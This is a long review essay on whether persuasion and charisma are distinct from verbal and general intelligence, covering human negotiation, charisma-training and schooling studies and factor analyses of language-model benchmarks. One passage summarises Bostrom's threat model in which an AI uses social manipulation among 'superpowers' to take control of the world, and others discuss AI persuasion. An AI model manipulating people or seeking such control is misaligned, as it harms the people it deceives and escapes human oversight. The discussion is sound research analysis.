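Negotiators can get a good deal by offering something in return, without changing anyone's mind. In 1965, the psychologists Carment, Miles and Cervin studied persuasion more directly by having people discuss an issue in pairs. They found that people who were more intelligent and more extraverted persuaded their partners more. This is some of the most direct evidence that intelligence helps people persuade, and it contrasts with the results for haggling. A buyer who talks freely can reveal their limit, but talking freely in an argument gives the speaker more chances to offer reasons.

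However, when two people disagree and one gives way, the other may be more persuasive or just harder to persuade. An intelligent person might hold out because they can answer every objection. To measure persuasiveness separately, researchers would need to see how the same person does with many partners, as in the 2008 negotiation study, and how those partners respond to other people.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, the psychologist William von Hippel and his colleagues tested 417 people in two studies and asked their friends to rate how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. Participants answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study, they also raced to locate dots and identify patterns. Friends rated faster people as more charismatic. This link held after the researchers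 accounted for IQ and personality, and speed mattered more than IQ.

Someone who thinks quickly may be able to consider more replies before a pause becomes awkward, and an untimed vocabulary test would not measure that speed. This resembles the finding that quick reasoning helps people tell believable lies aloud but not in writing. But the measure of charisma included being quick-witted, which is close to mental speed by definition. Mental speed also did not predict how well people handled conflict or interpreted feelings, so it seems to help with only one part of social skill. Friends can also find someone charismatic without being persuaded by them.

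People who persuade for a living may know less about persuasion than one would expect. In a 2024 study by David Broockman and colleagues, more than 1,500 people who work in politics predicted which of 172 campaign messages would change opinions. Their predictions were barely better than chance when compared with the messages' effects in experiments. Members of the public overestimated how much messages change minds in general, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than the public. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped much.

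This result is about generic persuasion, since each message went to many people. A canvasser who can't pick the best advertisement might still win over a voter on the doorstep by listening and adjusting. The messages may also have differed so little in their effects that nobody could have ranked them well. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that years of work in persuasion give people reliable knowledge of what persuades. Campaign staff rarely find out which message changed a vote, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

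### Team players and leaders

In 2021, the economists Ben Weidmann and David Deming applied the idea of repeated partners to teamwork. They tested people individually, randomly assigned each person to several teams, and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently caused their teams to do better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender.

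The contrast between the Eyes Test and IQ supports the idea of a social ability distinct from general intelligence, and random assignment makes it unlikely that team players merely had good teammates. But the prediction of team performance already accounted for individual skill at the tasks. If intelligence helps a team by making its members better at those tasks, the method subtracts much of that benefit before testing for a link with IQ. The lack of a link therefore means that team players contribute something beyond individual skill, not that intelligence is unimportant to teams. Weidmann and Deming estimated that social skill improves team performance about as much as IQ does. Their measure of social skill combined the Eyes Test with the team-player effect, so it partly reflects past success in teams.

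In a 2025 follow-up by Weidmann, Deming and Yixian Xu, people led groups of AI agents in solving problems, and also led several randomly assigned groups of humans. Their leadership scores with agents and with humans correlated at .81. Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. They scored higher on social intelligence, fluid intelligence and decision-making, but did not differ from other leaders in age, gender, ethnicity or education.

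A correlation of .81 means that most of what makes someone a good leader of people also makes them a good leader of AI agents. AI partners could therefore make the repeated-partner design much easier to run, since a researcher can give everyone the same set of partners and repeat the test as often as needed. The result gives less support to the idea of a purely social ability, because an AI agent has no mood to notice and will not resent a clumsy remark. The skills that carry over may be asking for the right information and putting it together, which could explain why fluid intelligence mattered here. The leaders and their groups also shared a goal, whereas persuasion usually begins with a disagreement.

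### How few studies measure both abilities

Very few studies have measured verbal ability and success at persuasion in the same people. Schlegel and colleagues found only four earlier negotiation studies that included mental ability. Those four relied on scores from the business-school admission test, which mixes verbal and quantitative questions. The Swiss reasoning test also mixed words with numbers and shapes. Carment, Miles and Cervin compared persuasion with intelligence in general. Weidmann and Deming measured what people contributed to a team rather than their success at persuasion, and Broockman and colleagues measured predictions.

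The negotiation studies suggest that some people reliably get better results than others, and that general intelligence explains little of the difference in how much they win for themselves. Almost no studies have tested whether vocabulary or verbal reasoning skill would explain more, or whether someone who can talk a stranger into a lower price can also change a friend's mind about politics.

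## From 2011: whether charisma and persuasion can be taught

The negotiation studies compared people as they already were. Training studies try to change people, so their results bear on whether someone can acquire social skill separately from verbal intelligence. Much of this research concerns charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber described as a gift that not everybody can have. But John Antonakis, the critic of emotional intelligence tests, and his colleagues define charisma as influence through values, symbols and emotions, and they tried to teach it as a set of techniques.

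### The twelve tactics

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011), in *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, list nine verbal and three nonverbal "charismatic leadership tactics". Bastardoz (2021), in *Signaling Charisma*, groups them by what they contribute to a speech:

- Framing: metaphors, stories and anecdotes, rhetorical questions, contrasts, and lists of three.
- Substance: expressing moral conviction, voicing what the group feels, setting ambitious goals, and showing confidence that people can reach them.
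- Delivery: gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

Suppose a manager plans to tell the staff, "We need to answer complaints faster." Using several of the tactics, the manager could instead say, "Why do customers leave us? Not because we make mistakes, but because we keep them waiting. They deserve an answer within a day, and I know you can give them one." The new version has a rhetorical question, a contrast, a moral appeal, a goal and an expression of confidence. It would also suit almost any team with a backlog of complaints.

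Using the tactics well takes judgment. In a class exercise, one student compared the company to an eagle flying high over the mountains, then said someone had shot off one of its wings but it would fly on with the other. In their research, Antonakis and colleagues therefore counted a tactic only when a speaker used it appropriately.

### Managers rated by their colleagues

The first of their two studies involved 34 volunteers, all middle managers at a large Swiss company. About ten colleagues rated each manager's charisma, and the researchers then randomly assigned half the managers to training, which began with a five-hour workshop of film scenes, practice speeches and feedback. Afterwards, the trained managers read a report on their colleagues' ratings, wrote a plan for improving and discussed it with the trainer. Including practice at work, they spent about 30 hours on the programme. The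 researchers asked them not to mention it to colleagues, so that the raters would not expect an improvement. Colleagues rated all the managers again three months after the workshop.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers' average rating rose from 2.46 to 2.99, while the untrained managers' rose from 2.49 to 2.88. After adjustment for earlier ratings and other differences, training raised ratings by almost half a standard deviation (*d* = .47).

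The untrained managers improved nearly three-quarters as much as the trained ones. Antonakis and colleagues suspect the untrained managers changed their behaviour because they knew their coworkers would rate them again. The questionnaire had also changed, from asking how often managers did certain things to asking how much coworkers agreed with statements about them, which could have raised everyone's scores. Without an untrained group, the researchers would have credited the whole increase to the training.

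Colleagues also came to see the trained managers as more competent and more like leaders, and liked them more in that role. But the training had no statistically significant effect on trust or on ratings of whether the manager could easily influence others, the measure closest to persuasion. The estimated effect on influence was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a study of 34 managers.

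In a further analysis, Antonakis and colleagues report that charisma strongly predicted influence. However, that analysis relied on the managers' charisma ratings from before training as well as on random assignment. Managers whom colleagues already found charismatic may have been influential for other reasons, such as experience.

### MBA students before and after training

In the second study, 41 MBA students prepared a four-minute speech announcing drastic decisions that their staff would dislike. They gave the speech on film, took a course on charismatic leadership, and gave the speech again six weeks later with the same main content and in the same clothes. The course included 20 hours of teaching, and the students spent 80 to 90 hours on it in total.

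On average, the students used 24% of the twelve tactics in the first speech and 48% in the second. No untrained group repeated the speech, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. To estimate how much, the researchers also scored general communication skills they had not taught, such as clear pronunciation and logical structure. These improved too. After adjusting for that improvement, they estimated the effect of training on use of the tactics at *d* = .75.

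The adjustment can't fully replace a control group, because practice might improve the use of rhetorical questions more than it improves pronunciation. One person coded all the first speeches for charismatic tactics and another coded all the second ones, so the students would also have seemed to improve if the second coder was more generous. But the two had agreed on 85% of their judgments in a trial with other speakers, so a difference between them is unlikely to explain a doubling.

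The effect sizes from the two studies measure different things. The managers' .47 reflects what colleagues thought of them, while the students' .75 reflects how many tactics they used. The paper's average of .62 combines the two, so it isn't an estimate of how much training improves the impression people make on others.

The researchers showed the speeches to 135 other students, none of whom saw both speeches by the same person. Speakers received higher ratings, including for their ability to influence others, for the speech in which they used more tactics. A speaker's looks or accent can't explain this, because they were the same in both speeches. But the researchers asked the students only about the speaker. They could have measured persuasion by asking whether the students now accepted the unpopular decisions the speeches were about.

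An experiment that Towler published in 2003 had a control group. People who heard the charismatic speeches had better outcomes than people who heard the control group's speeches. But Towler's participants were young students, so the results may not apply to experienced managers.

### A speech that raised output

*Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) measured what people did after a charismatic speech. In 2013, a children's hospital in Birmingham needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes, and the researchers hired temporary workers through an agency to do this at home. Before the workers left with their materials, an actor gave them a talk about the importance of the job. Some groups heard a standard speech, and others heard a charismatic one with much the same content. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

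Some of the changes to the script were small. In the standard version, which appears in *Non charismatic speech* (2023), the actor warns that "A bad letter might not help raise money." In the charismatic version, he first calls each letter a ticket for a child to attend Christmas, and the warning becomes "A bad letter is a bad ticket." He also uses far more gestures and facial expressions, and tells a story about a girl who rescues starfish.

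Workers who heard the standard speech completed 231 envelopes on average, and those who heard the charismatic speech completed 271, or 17% more. A third set of groups heard the standard speech but earned 12 pence for every envelope beyond 220, and they completed 278. Spot checks found no loss of quality in either case. The size of the speech's effect is uncertain because the comparison included only 76 workers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 34%.

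The experiment tested the speech, not whether people can be trained to give one. The same professional actor gave both versions from prepared scripts, so the result doesn't show that a course could teach an ordinary manager to write or deliver such a speech. The workers had also already accepted the job, so the speech led them to do more of it but didn't have to overcome disagreement.

Laboratory results were less consistent. Participants watched either a standard or a charismatic speech in favour of contributing to a shared fund, then played a game in groups of four in which each player decided how much to contribute and how much to keep. In two experiments, the charismatic speech made no significant difference. In a third, in which participants watched the speech together, it raised contributions by about 19%. Antonakis and colleagues cautiously suggest that charisma works better when people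 see others receiving the same message. But the effect in the third experiment was not significantly larger than in the first, so the variation between experiments could be due to chance.

In a separate study, the researchers added charismatic tactics to written messages from other participants, with no effect on contributions. The tactics may work only when the audience can see and hear the speaker, although the study differed from the others in several ways.

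### Training in emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence courses are closer to teaching people to understand others. *Training emotional competencies at the workplace*, a meta-analysis, combined 27 controlled trials and found an average improvement of .47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval .31 to .62). This probably overstates the benefit, because the pattern of results suggests that studies with disappointing findings were less likely to be published.

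Courses also vary widely around this average. The meta-analysis estimates that the true effect of a new course could be anywhere from −.34 to 1.29, so some courses might do harm. Harm is plausible, since Antonakis and colleagues cite a review in which 38% of programmes that gave people feedback on their performance made it worse. By contrast, *Emotional intelligence training among the healthcare workforce* reports randomised trials with effects from 0.51 to 3.8. An effect of 3.8 would put the average trained nurse or doctor above practically everyone in the comparison group, which suggests a fault in the study more than an unusually effective course.

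*Development and validation of an online emotional intelligence training program* reports one of the better-designed trials, which randomly assigned people to a ten-hour online course or a placebo course. Those who took the real course improved more, and their scores on an ability test, the MSCEIT, rose by just over five points. But the course was based on the same theory as the test, so people may have learned how the test's creators think about emotions without getting better at calming an angry colleague.

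It is unclear how long the gains last. Only 11 of the 50 studies in the workplace meta-analysis tested people again later. In those studies, scores were higher at the later test than immediately after training. People may have kept practising or become used to the questions, and this comparison had no control group to separate the two explanations. Emotion Researcher's *On the Efficiency of Emotional Intelligence Training in Adulthood* found that 63% of 46 studies had no follow-up, and *Can We “Brain-Train” Emotional Intelligence?* concludes that nobody can yet say how long the effects last.

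In a 2026 study of reviews of emotional intelligence research, Davis and Mahoney found that 95% of the reviews exaggerated the evidence, typically by stating a caveat and then making a confident claim anyway. *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence* concludes more modestly that training works but has medium effects. That seems reasonable for test scores, but it doesn't establish that trained people deal better with others.

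### Schooling also raises intelligence

People can learn charisma, but this doesn't show that it is distinct from verbal intelligence, because they can improve their verbal intelligence too. People learn words throughout their lives, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes the main purpose of schooling as training knowledge and skills of this kind.

Schooling also raises IQ scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of this effect from more than 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* summarises their results by stage of education. Starting school a year earlier raised IQ by 5.23 points, an extra year of basic education by 2.06, and an extra year of higher education by 1.20.

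The evidence for the first two figures is fairly strong because it comes from natural experiments. Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school are almost the same age, but one group has had an extra year of lessons. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes another case, in which Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven to nine years at different times in different areas. Among more than 100,000 men who took an IQ test for military service at 19, each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 points.

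The figure for higher education is weaker. Researchers compared people who had the same IQ score before some of them went on to further study. But early IQ tests contain measurement error, so those who continued may have been more intelligent from the start than their scores showed. Correcting for this error reduces the estimated effect.

Genetic evidence also suggests that schooling and intelligence affect each other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used inherited differences between people as a kind of natural experiment. It estimated that a year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, and that more intelligent people stay in education longer.

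These figures are for IQ as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain is verbal. The gain could come from better reasoning in general or from particular skills such as vocabulary. Either way, verbal intelligence isn't a fixed quantity to compare with a trainable social skill.

### Gains per hour

One ability might respond to training much faster than the other, even if people can improve both. The table compares gains per hour, assuming a school year has 1,000 hours of lessons and one standard deviation is 15 points on both IQ tests and the MSCEIT.

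| Training and outcome | Hours | Gain in standard deviations | Gain per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online emotional intelligence course, ability test | 10 | .33 | .33 |
| Charisma training for managers, colleagues' ratings | 30 | .47 | .16 |
| Charisma training for MBA students, tactics used | 85 | .75 | .09 |
| Starting school a year earlier, IQ | 1,000 | .35 | .003 |
| Extra year of basic education, IQ | 1,000 | .14 | .001 |

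The social courses seem to produce dozens or hundreds of times as much improvement per hour as schooling does in IQ, but most of this difference probably comes from what researchers measured. The courses taught a few skills, and researchers tested people on those skills or similar ones. Schools teach everything from long division to history, and any effect on IQ is a by-product. A ten-hour course on solving IQ puzzles might look just as efficient as the social courses. The first hours of training may also produce the largest gains, which would favour short courses.

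At the table's rates for schooling, 30 hours would add only about 0.06 to 0.16 IQ points, so the managers didn't become more charismatic by becoming more intelligent.

### What trainability can prove

If training improves charisma but not intelligence, the two must differ in some component. As with chess lessons, though, this doesn't make charisma a separate faculty. Vocabulary and verbal reasoning are both part of verbal intelligence, yet someone can learn twenty new words in an afternoon without getting better at reasoning in words. The managers may have learned a new way to use verbal skills they already had. This would fit the view that social skill is intelligence applied to people, since people can learn to apply intelligence better.

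Many of the tactics are themselves verbal skills. Nine of the twelve concern what a speaker says, and one would expect articulate people to be good at composing metaphors and contrasts. Bastardoz argues that such framing takes intelligence and comes more easily to intelligent people, and cites a 2012 study in which people with higher fluid intelligence produced more creative metaphors. He adds that the link between intelligence and these tactics may now be weaker because speakers can copy stories and phrases from the internet. A speaker who copies a metaphor can sound charismatic without being able to invent one, but may struggle when the next occasion calls for a different metaphor.

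Neither of the 2011 studies included an intelligence test, so they don't show whether the most articulate trainees improved the most.

The tactics also suit generic persuasion better than targeted persuasion. Voicing what a group feels requires knowing only what its members have in common. The envelope workers heard one of two fixed scripts, whatever their reasons for taking the job. The MBA students' audience watched a recording, so the speakers couldn't see who looked sceptical or find out which part of the decision bothered someone most. A course in targeted persuasion would have to teach people to ask questions and adapt their arguments to the answers.

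## 2014 to 2024: arguments from human abilities to language models

People can get better at persuasion by taking a course. Writers on AI disagree widely about whether a machine would acquire the same skill just by becoming more intelligent.

### Four predictions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which he separated from strategizing, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thought AI systems might have very different skill profiles, so one could have some of these powers without the others. But an AI that was good at AI research might be able to build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom also warned against imagining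 an advanced AI as a clever but nerdy person with no social sense.

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubted, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that more intelligence would bring much more influence. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen the "diminishing returns" of being cleverer. The dog is a poor example because it can't follow an argument. A person is also better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it meat.

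Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on such tests.

If leadership depends on many qualities at once, leaders can be unremarkable in intelligence even though more of it would improve anyone's chances. Suppose companies chose the top 0.1% of people on the total of sixteen unrelated and equally important traits. These people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.4 / √16 = 0.85 on each trait, including intelligence. The Swedish scores suggest that leaders need other qualities too, but they don't show what an AI would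 gain from intelligence far outside the human range.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". This prediction also assumes that the two abilities can develop at different rates, but with persuasion ahead instead of behind. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post.

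Altman did not define "superhuman persuasion". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that events proved him right, mainly because chatbots are always available, sound personal and almost always agree with their users. These qualities can give a chatbot great influence over a lonely person, but they don't show that it can win over someone who disagrees. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

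The fourth prediction came from cognitive scientists. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023, revised 2024), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, or knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, or using language to get things done. Persuasion falls under functional competence, since their examples include using words "to cajole, prevaricate, and flatter". They argued that learning to predict the next word gives a model formal but not necessarily functional competence. They also warned against the fallacy that anything good at language must be good at thinking.

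Formal competence, which covers grammar and the meanings of words, is narrower than verbal intelligence. Mahowald and colleagues count reasoning as functional competence, along with knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Their distinction is therefore a good reason not to infer persuasive skill from fluent prose. It is less useful for predicting whether a model that reasons well will persuade badly, because reasoning and persuasion both count as functional.

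### The argument in steps

The argument from people to language models has three steps:

1. Some people are articulate and analytical but bad at persuading others.
2. Verbal and persuasive ability can therefore come apart in a mind.
3. They can therefore come apart in a language model.

Some people with high verbal ability almost certainly have below-average social skill. If verbal and social scores correlate at .30 and both follow a bell curve, about 29% of the people in the top tenth for verbal ability will be below average socially. Even with a correlation of .68, about 6% will be. But few studies have measured verbal ability and success at persuasion in the same people, so nobody knows the figure for persuasion. EVR, the most famous case, doesn't help, because he failed at managing his life but may have been quite persuasive.

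Verbally intelligent people who persuade poorly are not evidence that the two abilities are separate if they could persuade others but don't try, or if they try only in settings that don't suit them. Even someone who is below average at persuasion can usually tell that a listener is bored, guess what a friend wants for dinner and talk a child into putting on a coat. Ordinary variation among people therefore shows that one ability can be somewhat weaker than the other, but not that a mind can have one and almost entirely lack the other.

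The inference from human minds to language models is the weakest step in the argument. A dissociation between two abilities in people is evidence about a language model only if whatever causes it has a counterpart in the model. A cold, for example, can take away someone's sense of smell without affecting their hearing because it blocks the nose. An electronic gas detector has no nose, so this is no reason to expect it to fail too.

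Even if the argument from human abilities fails, its conclusion could still be true. Many programs do one task very well and another not at all, so human cases aren't needed to show that a program could analyse arguments without being able to persuade. The human evidence would have to show that this gap is likely in a system that learned from human writing.

### Why correlations cannot settle it

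Most of the human evidence consists of correlations across people, which describe how a population varies. They don't show which mechanisms a single person or model needs.

Suppose success at persuasion is the sum of points for verbal skill and points for knowing the listener, and the two are uncorrelated. People average 90 points for verbal skill, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 points for knowing the listener, with a standard deviation of 3. An average person would lose 90 of their 100 points without any verbal skill, and only 10 without any knowledge of the listener. But verbal skill explains only 1² / (1² + 3²) = 10% of the variance in success, a correlation of about .32, because people differ less in it. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this that verbal skill hardly matters.

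Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, use height to show that a statistic about differences between people may not apply to any one person. If genes account for 80% of the differences in height between people, it doesn't follow that 1.60 metres of a two-metre man come from his genes and the rest from his surroundings. If everyone else died, the man would be as tall as before, but the 80% would be meaningless because there would be no differences left to explain.

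Two variables can even be related in one direction across people and in the opposite direction within each person. In another of their examples, coffee makes each person more neurotic, but the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic, perhaps because anxious people avoid it. Similarly, thinking harder about an argument could make each salesperson more persuasive even if the most analytical salespeople sold the least. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* calls it "logically untenable" to assume that theories about differences between people also describe what happens within each of them.

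Psychologists disagree about whether a factor such as *g* must exist within individuals. In 2003 Borsboom and two colleagues argued that differences between people in a factor may cause differences in their test scores even if the factor has no causal role within an individual. Weinberger objected that a factor can be a cause only if it acts within each person. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), where he credits Weinberger with making explicit how strong the assumptions behind factor models are.

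A correlation between abilities in people doesn't predict the correlation among language models. Vocabulary and social understanding may go together in people partly because good schooling and good health help with both. Models have neither, but they differ in size and in the amount of text they learned from, and more of either could raise many abilities together. Researchers have to test many models to learn how abilities vary among them.

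### Four causes of the human pattern

Studying causes is more useful, because one can ask of each whether a model has anything like it.

People use largely different brain areas for language and for thinking about other minds. In the brain-imaging study *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, people were presented with stories, dialogues and films without language. Activity in the brain's language areas tracked material with language more closely than material without it, and this difference was larger than in the areas for theory of mind. During the films without language, activity in the theory-of-mind areas tracked events more closely than activity in the language areas did. An injury can therefore impair speech but spare understanding of other people, as it did in Varley and Siegal's patient.

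Language models might similarly use different parts for different kinds of task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) examined five models on ten tasks. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can still do the task when activity everywhere else is replaced with activity from a different input. For example, a model might have a circuit for choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

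The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks or with one another, so Hanna and colleagues found no single language network like the brain's. However, a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse, which suggests a partial separation. This separation is between the form of language and its uses, not between analysing an argument and persuading someone. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* cautions that the known similarities between activity in models and in the brain's language areas are coarse and don't show that the two have similar circuits.

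If the two abilities used separate machinery, researchers could damage one and leave the other intact. But separate machinery doesn't imply that an undamaged model will persuade badly, just as having two brain networks doesn't make healthy people bad at persuasion. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that models would benefit from separate machinery, but accept that a system without it could in principle behave the same way.

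Motivation and emotion are a second reason some articulate people persuade badly. Some care more about being right than about winning anyone over, and others, like EVR, feel little about the outcome. The nearest counterpart in a language model is post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Developers may train a model to give balanced answers or to avoid manipulating people, and it may then make a weak case although it could make a strong one. If so, a clear instruction to persuade should improve its results at once, but it would not fix a lack of ability.

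Post-training can also make a model too agreeable. A chatbot that has learned to please its users may give way as soon as one objects. It would seem considerate, and users might like it, but it would change few minds. The stereotypical brilliant human analyst, by contrast, fails to persuade people by being too argumentative.

Other people have good arguments but deliver them badly. They speak in a monotone, avoid eye contact, or think of the right reply after the conversation has moved on. A model that works in text doesn't need a good voice or eye contact, and a pause of a few seconds matters little. If poor delivery is the problem, models should do better in writing than equally analytical people do in person. But a model working in text can't see a customer frown, as a salesperson can, so it has to ask a question or wait for an objection. Timing matters again for models that speak aloud,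 so a model could be more persuasive in text than in speech.

Unequal practice has the closest counterpart in language models. A person who spends twenty years on legal documents and avoids meetings will become better at documents than at meetings. Developers can train a model just as unevenly, because checking whether a program runs or a sum is right is much easier than checking whether a stranger has changed their mind. Barak and Edelman point out that current training methods suit tasks with short-term results that someone can grade. A single conversation is short enough, but finding out whether the listener stayed persuaded may take weeks.

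If this cause is right, a model trained heavily in mathematics and programming could be far better at analysis than at persuasion, and practice would narrow the gap. The second prediction has some indirect support. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, compared models' internal activity with recordings from people reading and listening to stories. Social and emotional intelligence was one of two areas that the models captured poorly, and the match improved after further training in those areas. This suggests that the shortfall was in what the models had learned, although a closer match to brain activity is not the same as better social skill.

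### What text teaches about persuasion

The case against applying the human pattern to models starts from this difference in practice. A person can read thousands of books and seldom talk to anyone, but a model's training text includes other people's attempts at persuasion, such as advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches, charity appeals and family arguments in novels. To predict the next sentence of a sales letter, a model has to learn what sales letters do. The same training therefore produces both fluency and persuasive technique, and a model would have difficulty acquiring one without a good deal of the other.

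Mahowald and colleagues give this view some support, although they stress the difference between language and thought. Children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because writing contains so much information about the world.

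The reply is that models learn mostly generic persuasion from writing. An advertisement addresses thousands of people at once, and a published speech includes the speaker's words but not what each listener believed before and after. People also seldom write down how they found out what someone else thought. For example, a manager may notice that a colleague objects to a plan only because nobody consulted him, and so ask for his advice. The only written record may be a polite email. Mahowald and colleagues describe a similar gap in common sense, which text underrepresents because people tend to mention what is new or unusual rather than what everyone knows.

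Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind that help explain what a model might miss. Associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour, such as knowing that people who talk fondly about lambs often respond to appeals about animal welfare. Causal theory of mind involves understanding beliefs and wishes as causes of behaviour, so that a speaker can work out what a listener would do after learning a particular fact. Writing is full of the associations, but to persuade a stranger, a speaker may also have to notice what they don't yet know about the listener, ask about it, and plan what to reveal.

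The reply has limits, because some of this process is written down. Novelists describe what characters think while others try to win them over, and people in online debates sometimes explain which argument changed their mind. Developers can also train models further on the models' own conversations. So the scarcity of written examples is a reason to expect models to learn targeted persuasion later, but not a reason to expect that they will never learn it.

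If the reply is right, a model should persuade well when most listeners would accept the same argument or when someone tells it what the listener believes. It should do worse when it has to find out the listener's beliefs itself. OpenAI's model o3 did worse in that situation with a simulated listener in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

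## From 2023: whether social ability is separate from general ability in language models

To tell whether social and general ability tend to go together in language models, researchers have to compare many models on many tests, as psychologists do with people. One model's trouble with one task isn't enough, such as o3's trouble with a listener whose beliefs it had to find out.

### Models in place of people

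Factor analysis of people starts with a table of test scores, with a row for each person and a column for each test. Researchers apply it to language models by giving each model a row and each benchmark a column. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score, such as the percentage of competition mathematics problems that a model solves. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single factor will explain most of the variance in scores.

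*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the first two studies of this kind. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models and found three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected separate factors like those in human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no arrangement of such factors fitted the scores acceptably.

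*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even more dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60%.

None of the ten benchmarks measures social skill. They cover science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge, long documents and following instructions. Tau-Bench, in which a model handles a simulated customer's requests, comes closest to a social test. It had a loading of .82 on the general factor, so it shared about 67% of its variance with that factor. The other third includes measurement error and variance specific to the benchmark, which might reflect some skill with customers. But the benchmark scores whether the model solves the customer's problem, regardless of how tactful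 it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and the best models did about as well as people on the text version. EVR also did well on that test, so a good score is not evidence of sound social judgment.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate out measurement error. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. These benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, so this study has no social test either.

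The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline over time in the share of variance explained by the first component. That share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, for example by training some models to reason at length before answering. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share for the latest models was 64%, but that group had only four models, too few for a statistical test. Seven models is also a small group, and one unusual release could change the result considerably.

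Krakauer also removed the general component and correlated the remaining scores. Most of the correlations were negative, averaging −.24, and Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. A simpler explanation is that subtracting what the five scores have in common leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have negative ones elsewhere. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1) = −.25.

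### Why a general factor appears almost automatically

Suppose a school gives a vocabulary test and a long-jump test to children aged 5 to 15. The scores will correlate strongly because older children do better on both, even though vocabulary doesn't affect jumping ability. Similarly, newer and larger language models tend to do better at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate.

In Krakauer's data, release date explained 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores, so its correlations with them were about .69 and .85. Even if the two abilities had nothing else in common, release date alone would make their scores correlate at about .69 × .85 = .58.

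After Krakauer removed the effect of date, the five benchmarks still correlated at .71 on average, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The .71 and the 77% are almost the same result, because if five tests all correlate at *r*, the first component explains (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variance, which is 77% when *r* is .71. If the five tests were unrelated, it would explain 20%.

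Differences in model size also raise the correlations between tasks. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The tasks correlated at .64 on average, and at .48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. One factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor is a stand-in for size rather than an ability.

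The results only partly support that argument. Size explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. When Kearns used a statistical model that included size, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But that model also transformed the scores to allow for a curved relation between ability and performance. Transforming the scores without including size produced almost the same two factors, so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor.

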